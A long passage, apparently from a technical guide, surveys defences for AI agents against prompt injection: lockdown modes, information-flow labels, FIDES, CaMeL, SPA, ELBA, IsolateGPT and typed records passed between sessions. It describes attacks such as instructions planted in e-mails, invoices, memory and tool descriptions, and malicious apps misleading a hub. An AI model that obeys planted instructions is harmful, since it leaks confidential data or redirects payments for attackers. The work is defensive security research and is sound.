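Some products offer part of such a boundary as a setting. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional mode that removes much of property C by closing outward channels. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The mode limits or turns off live web access, images in responses, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connections to other services and file downloads, among other features. It restricts images, probably because loading one from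 an outside server sends that server a request, and the image's address can contain stolen text.

Browsing in Lockdown Mode uses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An attacker's instructions in a stored page may still distort the agent's answer, but they can't make the agent send the conversation to the attacker in a web request. OpenAI enforces these limits in software and does not rely on the model to refuse the instructions.

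An organisation's administrators can still choose which connected apps, and which actions within them, remain available in Lockdown Mode. This makes the mode usable for real work, but it can also undo the protection. If the example company let its mail app send messages, the agent would again have a way to send data out. For reading and summarising confidential mail, the company could permit only the app's reading actions and have employees send the replies themselves.

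ChatGPT Atlas launched in October 2025 with a logged-out mode that removes property B instead. The agent browses without the user's credentials, which suits the company's Research session. Willison considers this a sound and well-tried pattern. He was less convinced by Watch Mode, which is supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks at another tab. When he tried it on GitHub and an online bank, the agent kept working after he switched to another application.

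GitHub's lockdown mode has nearly the same name as OpenAI's, but it removes part of property A by hiding text written by outsiders in public repositories. An administrator who sees "lockdown" in a product's settings therefore has to check which property it removes. GitHub's mode would not stop an agent from sending private code to an outside address, and OpenAI's would not stop an agent from reading a planted bug report if an administrator had allowed an app to fetch it.

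## How labels follow data through a session

Dividing the six servers among three sessions limits which data can be combined. Within a session, however, the host still checks each call without considering what the agent has already read, which is how the payslip session could send Anna's bonus to Ben. The host can account for earlier reads by labeling each piece of data with its confidentiality and integrity and carrying the label over to everything the agent derives from that data. Computer scientists call this information-flow control.

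### The two rules and label creep

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace the basic rules to two MITRE Corporation reports, one by Bell and LaPadula on confidentiality (1973) and one by Biba on integrity (1977).

- **Bell–LaPadula:** data may go only to a destination that is cleared for its level. A salary may not go to a server with clearance 1.
- **Biba:** data may influence an action only if it is at least as trustworthy as the action requires. A stranger's e-mail may not influence a payment.

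The example company can write each label in the notation of its trust classes, so that 1/U means internal and untrusted. A server's clearance sets the limit for the Bell–LaPadula rule. For the Biba rule, the company must add a requirement for each kind of call, because the trust class records only the integrity of what a server returns. The company requires a trusted context for payments and payroll changes. It accepts an untrusted context for lookups, which change nothing, and for sending mail and editing customer records, which a human approves.

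When data from two sources comes together, the result takes the higher confidentiality and the lower integrity:

(*c*₁, *i*₁) ⊔ (*c*₂, *i*₂) = (max(*c*₁, *c*₂), min(*i*₁, *i*₂)),

where U counts as lower than T. The same rule gives the label of a whole context. A host can't tell which words in the context led the model to propose a call, so it has to assume that all of them did.

Suppose all six servers shared one session, and an employee asked the agent to look up a former colleague who is now a customer and then check his last payslip. The context starts as public and trusted. The company labels whatever a server returns with that server's clearance level and output integrity.

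| What the agent has read | Context label | Calls the host blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | 0/T | None |
| The request and a customer record | 1/U | Web search and the PDF converter, on confidentiality. Payments and payroll changes, on integrity |
| The request, a customer record and a payroll entry | 2/U | All of the above, plus mail and customer records, on confidentiality |

After two reads, the agent can only look things up in payroll and payments and answer the employee. It can't search the customer records again, because the search terms could contain the salary. Researchers call this gradual loss of permitted actions label creep. The label can't come down during the session, because the text that raised it is still in the context. *APPA* (2026), which describes a system of this kind, shows that a session's label can change only a limited number of times. With the company's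 labels, the limit is three changes, two in confidentiality and one in integrity, and the two reads used all three.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used a simulator to test whether better system design could prevent label creep. The simulations varied how agents were connected, how many there were and which tools each one had. Some features of the layout predicted the loss of useful work with a rank correlation of up to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. Design choices matter a great deal, but they could not fully prevent the loss. The study concludes that systems also need a way to lower labels deliberately.

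### How FIDES checks calls and hides data

Microsoft researchers developed FIDES to keep agents useful under these rules. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it labels every message, tool result and stored value, and how it withholds some data from the planning model, the model that proposes calls. If an employee of the example company asked the agent to forward a customer's latest message to a colleague, FIDES would work as follows:

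1. The request enters the context with the label public and trusted.
2. The model proposes a call to read the customer's thread. The host checks the call against its policy and makes it.
3. A small program around the mail tool labels each field of the result. The message text is internal and untrusted.
4. The host compares these labels with the context's label. Because the text would raise the context's label, the host stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The context stays public and trusted.
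5. The model proposes a call to send mail, with the colleague as recipient and the variable's name as the body.
6. The host replaces the name with the stored text, which still has its own label, and checks the call again. The choice of tool and recipient came from a trusted context, and the colleague may read internal mail, so the call passes.
7. The host makes the call. It gives the result the combined label of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read.

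An ordinary agent with the same labels would have put the customer's text into the context at step 4, so every later proposal would have counted as untrusted.

FIDES can also use finer labels than the company's three levels. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read a piece of data, and combining two labels keeps only the people on both lists. Suppose Anna and the payroll clerk may read Anna's payslip, and Ben and the clerk may read Ben's. A message based on Anna's payslip may go to Anna but not to Ben, and a message from a context that contains both payslips may go only to the clerk. An integrity label can list everyone who could have written the data, and combining two labels merges the lists.

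The planning model's next step sometimes depends on the contents of a hidden value. The model can open the variable, which raises the context's label, or it can send a query to a second model that reads the text but has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable with the same label as the text. The host can restrict this answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, and record the form in the label. A policy may then let the planning model act on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted e-mail but not on the e-mail's full text.

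Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, with an attacker who knew the agent's tools and planted instructions to use them. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. The 21 succeeded because FIDES's planning model could open a hidden text and follow the instructions in it. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either agent. These counts exclude runs that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks but that the researchers inspected and did not consider real. In some of those runs, the policy had blocked the attacker's call.

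Since the checks alone stopped the attacks, the main benefit of hiding data was that the agent could finish more tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks finished with no attack present:

| Model and design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
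| GPT-4o, FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, ordinary agent, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, ordinary agent with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four settings, o1 finished 84% of the tasks without protection and 61% with FIDES. The ordinary agent did better on travel because the policy allowed most travel tools in an untrusted context, so hiding data only made the work harder. Both models date from 2024, and a newer one would probably handle the variables better, as o1 did compared with GPT-4o. A better model would not help with tasks that ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, because the policy blocks those tasks by design.

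No attack succeeded, but this result also depends on how the researchers set the labels. They marked every data field that an AgentDojo attack uses as untrusted, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. The example company would have to identify such fields itself.

In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Microsoft's documentation describes the feature as experimental.

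### Whether FIDES leaves enforcement to the model

In September 2026, Shim, Karim and colleagues disputed that FIDES works independently of the model. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, a paper on privacy leaks, they write that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, so anyone who confuses the model can get past it.

The published algorithm contradicts this. The program that carries out calls checks the policy after the model proposes a call and before the tool receives it. If the check fails, the program does not make the call. Microsoft also documents that the framework enforces policies before a sensitive tool runs. The model chooses which calls to propose and which variables to open. A bad choice can raise the context's label and prevent the agent from finishing its task, but it can't switch off the check. Shim and colleagues did not run FIDES in their experiments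 because, they explain, it serves a different purpose and did not fit their test software.

Their attacks nevertheless raise a problem that the FIDES tests did not cover. In one, an outsider creates a shared page and asks the agent to add its notes on a man's health, as if this were routine teamwork. The request contains no planted command, and the agent complies. FIDES assumes that the agent's tasks come from a trusted user. If the operator labelled an outsider's request as trusted, the policy Costa and colleagues used for sending messages would allow the disclosure, because it permits a breach of confidentiality whenever the context is trusted. A strict Bell–LaPadula check would block the disclosure whether the request was labelled trusted or untrusted.

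FlowSeal, Shim and colleagues' system, also has a program that intercepts every outgoing call. But when the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate language model compares the outgoing text with the protected records and decides whether the text is safe to release. The researchers' security proof does not cover that model's errors. In their tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. These are good results, but FlowSeal uses a language model for a decision that FIDES makes by comparing labels.

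### Plans made before the agent reads untrusted text

The idea of hiding text behind variables comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). The pattern divides the work between a privileged language model, which can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined one, which reads untrusted text but can't call tools. The host stores the quarantined model's answers in variables and gives the privileged model only the variable names, so instructions in untrusted text never reach a model that can call tools.

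The pattern protects the choice of steps but not the values used in them. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The privileged model plans to find the document, find Bob's address and send the mail. The quarantined model looks for the address in the meeting notes. If an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes with their own, the agent follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

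Google DeepMind designed a system called CaMeL to fix this flaw. As Willison explains, it turns the user's request into a program in a Python-like language and checks the data going into and out of each step. According to Girrens and Wang, each value has a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy. A mail tool's policy could therefore reject an address that came from the meeting notes. Such policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels can't, but the protection depends on someone writing each policy correctly.

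CaMeL writes its program before the agent has read any data. This is a drawback when the right steps depend on the contents of the data, such as when a user asks the agent to complete the tasks on a to-do list. Costa and colleagues found that 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks were of this kind, compared with 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

#### Agents that keep data between requests

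A clean plan may not stay clean if the agent has a memory. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch a supplier's invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a planted instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the agent loads the stored text into its context, the instruction can change the plan. Even if the plan stays correct, the agent can send the money to the attacker's account.

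Their system, SPA, is designed for such agents. For each request, the planning model writes one complete plan, and a program checks the labels along every path through it before any tool runs. The check also covers decisions. If the plan contains "if the e-mail asks for a refund, pay it", the payment depends on untrusted text, so the program rejects the plan. The program doesn't report the rejection to the planning model, so the model can't keep revising the plan until it passes.

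SPA stores each result with its label. In later requests, the planning model receives only a description of the result (such as "invoice details"), its format, and the request that produced it. When a plan retrieves the result, it also gets the original label. On Tuesday, the account number would still be labeled untrusted, so the program would reject the payment.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with the small model GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on a version of it that spreads each task over several requests:

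| Test | Label checks | Tasks finished without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Label checks nearly halved the number of finished tasks but could prevent only a few attacks, because attacks rarely succeeded even without them. With the checks on, SPA had rejected the plan in two of the runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks.

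The tests provide little evidence about attacks that lie dormant in memory. When the researchers turned off the label checks and let the planning model read the stored data itself, the attack success rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. They acknowledge that the standard AgentDojo attack hardly tests this route. The main reason to expect SPA to protect against Monday's invoice is therefore its design.

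#### Sub-agents that keep their tools

Under the dual-LLM pattern, the model that reads a customer's complaint can't look up her order, because it has no tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a system, ELBA, that removes this restriction. The agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell. Haskell's type checker, which tests whether the parts of a program fit together, rejects any program that uses an operation the developer has not allowed. An existing Haskell library tracks labels while the program runs.

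The main agent can start a sub-agent with its own label. When the sub-agent reads the complaint, its label becomes untrusted, but it can still call any tool that accepts untrusted input. For example, it could look up the order but not make a payment. The sub-agent returns its answer in a sealed form, which the main agent can pass to another tool without reading it, so the main agent's label does not change.

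Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The four current models they used resisted all 105 standard attacks even without label checks, so these attacks could not show whether the checks worked. They then simulated a worst case, in which every sub-agent that reads a planted instruction receives it as its task. Without checks, up to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With checks, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded. During these attacks, the agents finished 67% to 76% of the users' tasks without checks and 40% to 48% with them. The simulation is better evidence for label checks than a test in which the model may refuse the attack, because the sub-agents had already received the planted instruction as their task.

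ELBA also completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies. Some of that advantage may come from the policies, since the researchers wrote a new kind for ELBA.

### Declassification and endorsement

Under the strict rules, the example company can send an invoice to the outside PDF converter only by declassification, a deliberate exception that releases particular data for a stated purpose. The corresponding exception for integrity is endorsement, which means accepting untrusted data as trusted. If a customer e-mails new bank details for a refund, an employee can call her on a known number to confirm the details and then endorse the account number. The rest of the e-mail remains untrusted.

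*Agent libOS* (2026) summarises earlier research that sorts declassification rules by what is released, who may release it, where and when. The company could settle each point for its invoices:

- **What:** one finished invoice, without the customer's payment history.
- **Who:** an employee in sales.
- **Where:** the converter's registered address.
- **When:** once, after the employee has seen the document.

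Endorsement is an exception to the labelling rules that lets untrusted data become trusted, so an attacker who could trigger it would not need to break the rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents that exchange labelled data, includes two safeguards. Endorsing a value can't lower its confidentiality, so a password remains secret even after someone has confirmed that it is genuine. If the program reaches the endorsement only because of untrusted data, the value stays untrusted, so a stranger's e-mail can't lead an agent to endorse the stranger's own bank details.

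Costa and colleagues apply a similar principle to declassification. Their policy for sending messages allows data to reach someone who is not on the data's list of readers if the decision came from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended it. This would not have protected Anna, because the payslip session contained no untrusted text and the policy would have treated the message to Ben as intentional. For payroll data, the company should enforce the confidentiality rule strictly and require a person to approve each exception.

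The yes-or-no answers in FIDES are a limited form of endorsement. One answer carries a single bit, which is too little to hold a planted instruction, but the attacker may still control whether the answer is yes or no. That is enough to cause harm if "yes" leads to a refund. Many answers together can also carry a message, since 20 of them allow about a million combinations. The company should therefore limit both what the agent may do after an answer and how many questions it may ask about the same text. Costa and colleagues did not restrict answers to fixed forms in their tests, so their results do not show how well such restrictions work.

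They also mention that a system could mark a document as trusted after a prompt injection detector has passed it, but they warn against relying too heavily on detectors. Researchers have easily broken published detectors, so the company should not let a clean scan authorise a payment. Approval by a person is safer but takes time, so some newer planners look for steps that need fewer approvals.

### Fixed labels and tracked labels

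Partitioning assigns each of the company's three sessions a label in advance, on the assumption that the session will read the most confidential and least trustworthy data its servers can return. Research has the label 0/U, Correspondence has 1/U and Finance has 2/T. Tracking instead starts from 0/T and changes the label only when the agent reads something.

With these three sessions, the labels cannot creep. Every server in a session has a clearance equal to the session's level, so nothing the agent reads there can block a later call on confidentiality grounds. The finance session also stays trusted as long as its servers return only what staff entered. The host only has to keep the sessions apart and does not have to label individual messages or fields.

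The disadvantage is that the host treats every session as the worst case. If an employee opens a Correspondence session and dictates a message to a customer without having the agent read anything, the fixed label is still 1/U, so a person has to approve the message. A tracked label would still be 0/T, and the company could let the agent send the message without approval. But tracking can stop a task halfway. The agent may have collected half the information for a report when one more read blocks the tool it needs to deliver the report.

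The two methods work well together because the partition limits what each session can reach, and tracking makes finer distinctions within that limit. In Correspondence, the host could label each customer's records with the people allowed to read them and keep the records in variables. The agent could then work on two customers' orders in one session, and the host would block a message to one customer that contained the other's prices. If the host failed to label one source, the mistake could expose customer data but not salaries, because Correspondence has no access to payroll.

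### What labels miss

Labels protect only if they are correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) counts labels, and the programs that copy and check them, as part of the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the rest of the system to be secure. Some labels are guesses. Costa and colleagues assumed in their tests that an e-mail's readers were its sender and recipients, although someone might have shared it more widely. If the payroll server returns a contractor's words from a notes field and the host marks them as trusted, the agent may act on those words when making a payment. A source without a label causes the same problem, as the unmonitored web tool did in *MCPHunt*.

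Tool descriptions also need labels. FIDES assumes that they are trustworthy, so a poisoned description would influence the planning model while the context still counted as trusted. The company could endorse each description after a reviewer has read it and withdraw the endorsement when the description's fingerprint changes. This is more practical than labeling descriptions from outside firms as untrusted, because every session that loaded one would then start out untrusted. SPA has an optional mode in which the planning model never reads the descriptions of installed tools and instead uses descriptions that another model writes from the user's request alone. The host later matches these to real tools, and about three quarters of the runs failed at the matching step.

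An agent can also reveal information through its choices. Suppose it searches the web for a recruitment agency only if a confidential file says that an employee is leaving. The search terms contain nothing from the file, but anyone who sees the search learns something about it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean blocking nearly every public action after a confidential read. Shim and colleagues exploited a similar effect by having an outsider give the agent a page of true and invented facts about a person and ask it to delete the wrong ones. The agent wrote nothing confidential, but the entries it left were the true ones. In the FIDES tests, the policy for deleting files and e-mails checked only integrity. A company that shares pages with outsiders should treat a deletion there as a message to everyone who can see the page.

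Finally, text can do harm even when its label is correct. One AgentDojo attack makes a travel assistant praise and recommend a particular place. FIDES does not prevent this, because the attack sends no private data and does not change which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues note that the text still has its untrusted label, which the host could show to the user or use to block the text.

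At the example company, a fraudster posing as a supplier could e-mail new bank details. The agent would summarise the message accurately in a Correspondence session, and the summary would carry the label 1/U. If an employee then typed the account number into a Finance session, the host would label it trusted because it came from staff. Showing the untrusted label beside the summary would give the employee a reason to phone the supplier before entering the number.

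## How results pass between sessions

A supplier e-mails an invoice to the example company. The agent reads it in a Correspondence session, which has access to the mail server, but can pay it only in a Finance session. Much useful work spans sessions like this, so the company has to let some information pass between them. If the whole e-mail passes, an outsider's text reaches the session that can send money, and separating the sessions gives no protection for this task.

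Operating systems long ago solved a similar problem by isolating programs from each other. Programs that a user runs in sequence cannot read each other's memory, and they exchange results only through explicit channels such as temporary files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares agents with this design and reports no deliberate equivalent in the agents it covers, whose tools leave their results in one shared context.

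### Four forms of crossing

An employee can move the result from one session to another herself. If she reads the invoice and types a supplier number and an amount into Finance, the worst outcome is a wrong number. If she pastes in the whole e-mail, she also pastes any instructions planted in it, including ones she can't see, such as white text on a white background. The host will treat all of it as trusted staff input.

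The Correspondence model could instead write a free-text summary for Finance. This works for almost any task, but the model has read the attacker's text, and instructions in an e-mail could make it add that the director has already approved a new bank account. Even a faithful summary would repeat the supplier's claim that its account has changed. Girrens and Wang therefore keep the e-mail's untrusted label on the summary.

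A record with fixed fields leaves much less room. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let a model that reads untrusted text pass only four types of value to the model that acts:

- whole numbers
- decimal numbers
- yes or no
- a choice from a list that the developer wrote in advance

None of these can hold a sentence, and the design limits the length of lists so that many values together can't spell one out.

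Such a record can carry a lot of useful information. In one of three cases that Jacob and colleagues tested, an agent repairs software after a stranger reports a bug. The model that reads the report passes on the type of bug, the number of the file and the lines where the fault probably lies. A second model, which has never read the report, examines a clean copy of the program and writes three repair plans. A judge that has read the report picks one, but returns only the plan's number. The stranger can therefore influence which plan is chosen but can't write any of its text. The other two cases were a shopping agent and a calendar agent. Jacob and colleagues report that no injection succeeded in any of the three cases and that the agents could still do useful work.

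They explicitly exclude attacks that use false but well-formed values. Such attacks can affect the shopping agent, which reduces each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance, and takes the median of each. A single dishonest review can't give the agent instructions and will barely move the median, but a seller who posts enough of them can still get the agent to buy a bad product.

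The company can also pass a reference, which is a name for stored data that the receiving model never reads. The dual-LLM pattern and FIDES use references within a task, and SPA uses them between requests. In Girrens and Wang's tests of SPA, when an earlier request had saved a result that a later plan needed, the plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% of the time with them.

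In SPA without label checks, letting the planning model see the normally hidden stored results raised the share of finished tasks by only 3.4 percentage points on average. Banking tasks rose from 56.2% to 81.3%, while travel tasks fell from 70.0% to 50.0%. A reference works for a document that the agent only has to forward or file, but not for a value the model needs to make a decision. Hiding a fraudster's account number from the model also does not make the number safer to use.

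The forms differ in what would happen to a sentence in the supplier's e-mail that says "our bank details have changed":

| Form of crossing | What the Finance model reads | What happens to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A person copies text | Whatever she types or pastes | It crosses if she pastes the e-mail or believes the claim |
| Free-text summary | Text by a model that has read the e-mail | It probably crosses, perhaps in more convincing words |
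| Record with fixed fields | A few numbers, dates and choices | It can't cross unless the record has a field for bank details |
| Reference | A name such as "invoice document" | The model never reads it, but a tool that opens the document might |

### IsolateGPT

*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete system built around controlled crossings. The system runs third-party apps, which are much like tool servers: each has a plain-language description and usually some functions to call. Every app has its own compartment, called a spoke, with a separate language model and memory. A central hub receives the user's requests and connects the spokes. The hub and the spokes run as separate processes, and the system restricts each app's network requests to its own internet domain.

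The hub has a planning model and a memory, but an ordinary program without a language model handles its messages, and each spoke has a similar program. A planted instruction can't make these programs send a message elsewhere, because they follow fixed steps and do not interpret the text they carry.

Suppose a user asks the system to e-mail a report from her cloud drive:

1. The hub's planner chooses the mail app as the main app and notes that the drive app may have to help. The hub starts the mail spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and any stored data it needs.
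2. The mail spoke's model works out that it needs a file. Its program asks the hub for that function, without learning which app will provide it.
3. The hub replies with the format for a request and the format of the answer to expect. It identifies the other spoke only by a temporary code.
4. The mail spoke fills in the request. The hub asks the user for permission and passes the request to the drive spoke.
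5. The drive spoke's program checks the format and discards a malformed request. Otherwise its model uses the drive app and returns an answer in the agreed format.
6. The hub asks for permission again and delivers the answer. The mail spoke's program checks the format before its model reads it.
7. The user confirms the e-mail before it goes out.

The user can grant permission once, for the current session, or permanently. The system does not offer permanent permission for irreversible actions, such as sending mail or buying something. The permission dialog also shows a warning if a request does not match the plan the hub made at the start. For example, suppose the user asks only for a summary of her mail, but an e-mail contains an instruction for the mail spoke to fetch a confidential document. The user sees a warning because the hub's plan does not include the drive.

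Wu and colleagues allow looser formats than Jacob and colleagues do. A program can check a date or a whole number by itself, but some apps need to exchange free text, which the user has to check for malicious instructions. Wu and colleagues also suggest that programs could check web addresses, which is riskier than checking a date because a correctly formed address can contain stolen data.

#### Tests of attacks, functions and speed

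Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with VanillaGPT, a version they built without isolation. Both ran on a June 2023 version of GPT-4. They tested each system with 1,598 attacks in which one app tried to misuse another, steal its data or steal data from the system's memory. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% got as far as a permission dialog, which always contained a warning.

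These attacks fail only if the user refuses. Wu and colleagues assumed that users refuse whenever they see a warning, but did not test this with real users. Even a user who accepted everything would have let through at most 7.6% of the attacks, because the others never reached a point where they could cross between sessions. The percentages reflect how susceptible an old model was to the attacks, so they are a poor guide to the risk with a current one.

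One case study has no attacker and may be closer to ordinary office work. A user told a medical app about her recent heart surgery and later used a travel app to book a flight. Both apps made vague requests for personal data. VanillaGPT included the surgery in the booking. IsolateGPT requested her permission before sharing anything. She refused, so she had to type in her name and other details again.

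For functions and speed, Wu and colleagues used 103 requests from public test sets. Both systems gave the right final answer in every test with one app or several independent apps, and in 95% of those in which apps had to work together. IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the running time for about three quarters of the requests, but this figure hides a large difference between kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Number | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT | Increase |
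|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several independent apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several apps working together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Most of the requests needed one app or none. Those that needed several apps, which are the reason for having a crossing, took about twice as long. Most of the extra time went into planning and memory, since each spoke has to plan with its own model. Every spoke started afresh in the measurements, which would not be necessary in daily use. But every permission was also granted automatically, so the results leave out the time a person needs to read the dialogs. On a tenth of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. GPT-4o, a newer model, already cost about a twelfth as much as the version tested.

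The tasks were also simple. In the test with several independent apps, the agent had to type a word using 26 apps, one for each letter of the alphabet. Equal success on such tasks does not show that isolated apps could handle a disputed invoice equally well.

#### Attacks on the hub and later designs

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, found three ways to attack IsolateGPT. All three involve two taxi apps whose fares the user wants to compare:

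- The malicious app returns a message that all fare apps are compromised. The hub stops before it asks the honest app and gives the user a vague error message.
- The malicious app returns text that its own spoke repeats word for word. The hub reads the text and reports an inflated fare for the honest app.
- The malicious app's description tells the hub's planner to leave the honest app out.

The first two attacks are possible because a model in the hub reads the apps' raw output when deciding the next step. Wu and colleagues had demonstrated a similar attack on fares and reported that isolation stopped it, because an empty spoke combined the results. The hub that Li, Mallick and colleagues describe uses its own model to combine them. A program that only relays messages can't follow injected instructions, but this gives little protection if a model at either end reads whatever text the program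 delivers.

ACE plans from the user's request alone, before any model reads an app's description or output. The plan names abstract apps, such as "load document", and gives each a fixed type of input and output. A later step matches them to installed apps, one pair at a time, so that one app's description can't stop another app from being matched. The system then checks where data would flow and runs each app in isolation with only the data it needs. SPA's optional planning mode follows the same idea.

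*Confused ChatGPT* (2026) proposes a separate context for each app connected to ChatGPT. A mediator gives the app a summary of the relevant part of the conversation and checks what the app returns. The app can't write directly to the main conversation or to another app's context. This limits what the app can learn and influence, though a poor summary could still include private details the app doesn't need.

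Most work on isolation doesn't address how results pass between sessions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists five isolation systems and describes only one, IsolateGPT, as governing how apps exchange data. Another, ceLLMate, controls browser agents by checking the web requests they send.

### The invoice record

At the example company, the supplier's invoice passes from Correspondence to Finance as a record with four fields: supplier number, invoice number, amount and due date. The agent in Correspondence reads the e-mail and fills in the fields. A program in the host checks their format and starts a Finance session. That session's context contains a payment request in the company's fixed wording, with the values inserted. The e-mail and the agent's comments on it stay in Correspondence.

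The record has no field for a bank account. The payments server holds a supplier file that only staff can edit, and its payment tool accepts a supplier number and looks up the account in that file. An e-mail announcing new bank details therefore cannot redirect the payment, however convincing it is. If the supplier really has changed banks, an employee confirms the change by phoning a number already on file and then updates the supplier file.

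Zhou and colleagues enforce a similar rule in a literature-search agent, which may add only entries from the publication database DBLP to a bibliography. The type checker rejects any program that tries to write an entry the agent composed itself. In both cases, the tool accepts the most important value only from a source the attacker can't edit.

The supplier chooses the invoice number, which often contains letters. If the field accepted any text, an attacker could write an instruction there. The host therefore limits the number to 12 characters, allows only letters, digits and hyphens, and passes it as a reference. The payments server prints it on the transfer, but the Finance model never reads it.

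The other three fields leave little room for a hidden message. If the company has 200 suppliers, pays at most €99,999.99 at a time and accepts due dates within 90 days, there are about

200 × 10⁷ × 90 = 1.8 × 10¹¹

possible combinations, or roughly 37 bits. That is less than five characters of ordinary text.

It is still enough for a fraud. If the order was for €4,800 and the invoice asks for €48,000, the false amount fits its field perfectly and would go to the supplier's genuine account. The company therefore compares each value with something that outsiders can't write, such as the purchase order that staff entered on the payments server:

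| Field | What a false value could do | Check before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier number | Pay the wrong supplier | This supplier has an open purchase order |
| Invoice number | Get the same invoice paid twice | The company has not yet paid this number to this supplier |
| Amount | Make the company overpay | The amount does not exceed what is still unpaid on the order |
| Due date | Make the company pay too early | The date fits the payment terms in the supplier file |

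The check on the amount also prevents a second payment when a supplier sends the same invoice twice under different numbers, because the first payment leaves nothing owed on the order. It does not catch an invoice for goods that never arrived, so someone in the warehouse has to confirm the delivery.

When Finance accepts the record, it endorses four values from an untrusted e-mail, and the checks justify that endorsement. Because the record has fixed fields, an attacker can influence only a handful of values rather than anything the agent might do. Each of those values needs its own check against an independent source, and a field that the company can't check should go to a person or stay out of the record. Once a record has passed every check, the agent has hardly anything left to decide, so an ordinary program could make the payment. The Finance agent is more useful for records that fail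 a check, such as one for an invoice that covers two orders.

Finance's answer needs a fixed form too. Jacob and colleagues place no limits on what the acting model may send back to the model that reads untrusted text, because the reading model can't choose any actions. In the example company, however, the Correspondence agent drafts mail to outsiders. If Finance returned a free-text error such as "payment refused, only €312 left in the account", that sentence could end up in a reply to the supplier. Finance therefore returns only the invoice number and one of three words: paid, held or refused.

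### Shared memory

These controls achieve little if both sessions use the same memory. Suppose the Correspondence agent reads the supplier's e-mail and saves a note that supplier 114 now uses a different account. Two weeks later, a Finance session loads the note along with the agent's other notes about suppliers. The note has passed between sessions without a record, a check or anyone's permission, and by then nobody can easily tell that it came from an outsider. The payment tool would still use the account on file, but the agent might advise an employee to change the file. Information can also leak the other way if Finance saves a salary and Correspondence loads it while drafting a reply.

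Even IsolateGPT keeps a central memory. The hub logs the messages between the user and all the spokes, and a language model condenses them into a summary that the hub's planner reads with later requests. A spoke needs the user's permission to receive data from this memory, but the planner can read it without permission. If a sentence planted in an app's answer ended up in the summary, it could influence later plans and the warnings in the permission dialogs, which depend on those plans. Wu and colleagues consider the warnings reasonably reliable, partly because they assume the data in the hub's memory is vetted.

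The example company keeps a separate memory for each kind of session and turns off automatic notes in Finance. If a fact about a supplier will be needed in later Finance sessions, an employee enters it in the supplier file, where others can see who wrote it and when. The company also deletes the notes that the agent collected when all six servers shared one session, because nobody can tell which of them came from a stranger's e-mail.

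## What separation costs in finished tasks, approvals and upkeep

With all six servers in one session, the example company's agent could have both read a supplier's e-mail and paid the invoice. Now the task needs two sessions, a record with four fields and a check on each field. The company has to weigh the attacks such restrictions prevent against the tasks that fail, the approvals people have to give and the work of keeping the rules up to date.

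### Attack success and finished tasks

In the January preprint *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) measured attack success and task completion at three levels of isolation. They adapted 312 attack scenarios from the test suite InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, and added 137 of their own, for a total of 847. The agents used five MCP servers: one each for files, code repositories, a database and Slack messages, and one built to be hostile. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which newer models have since replaced.

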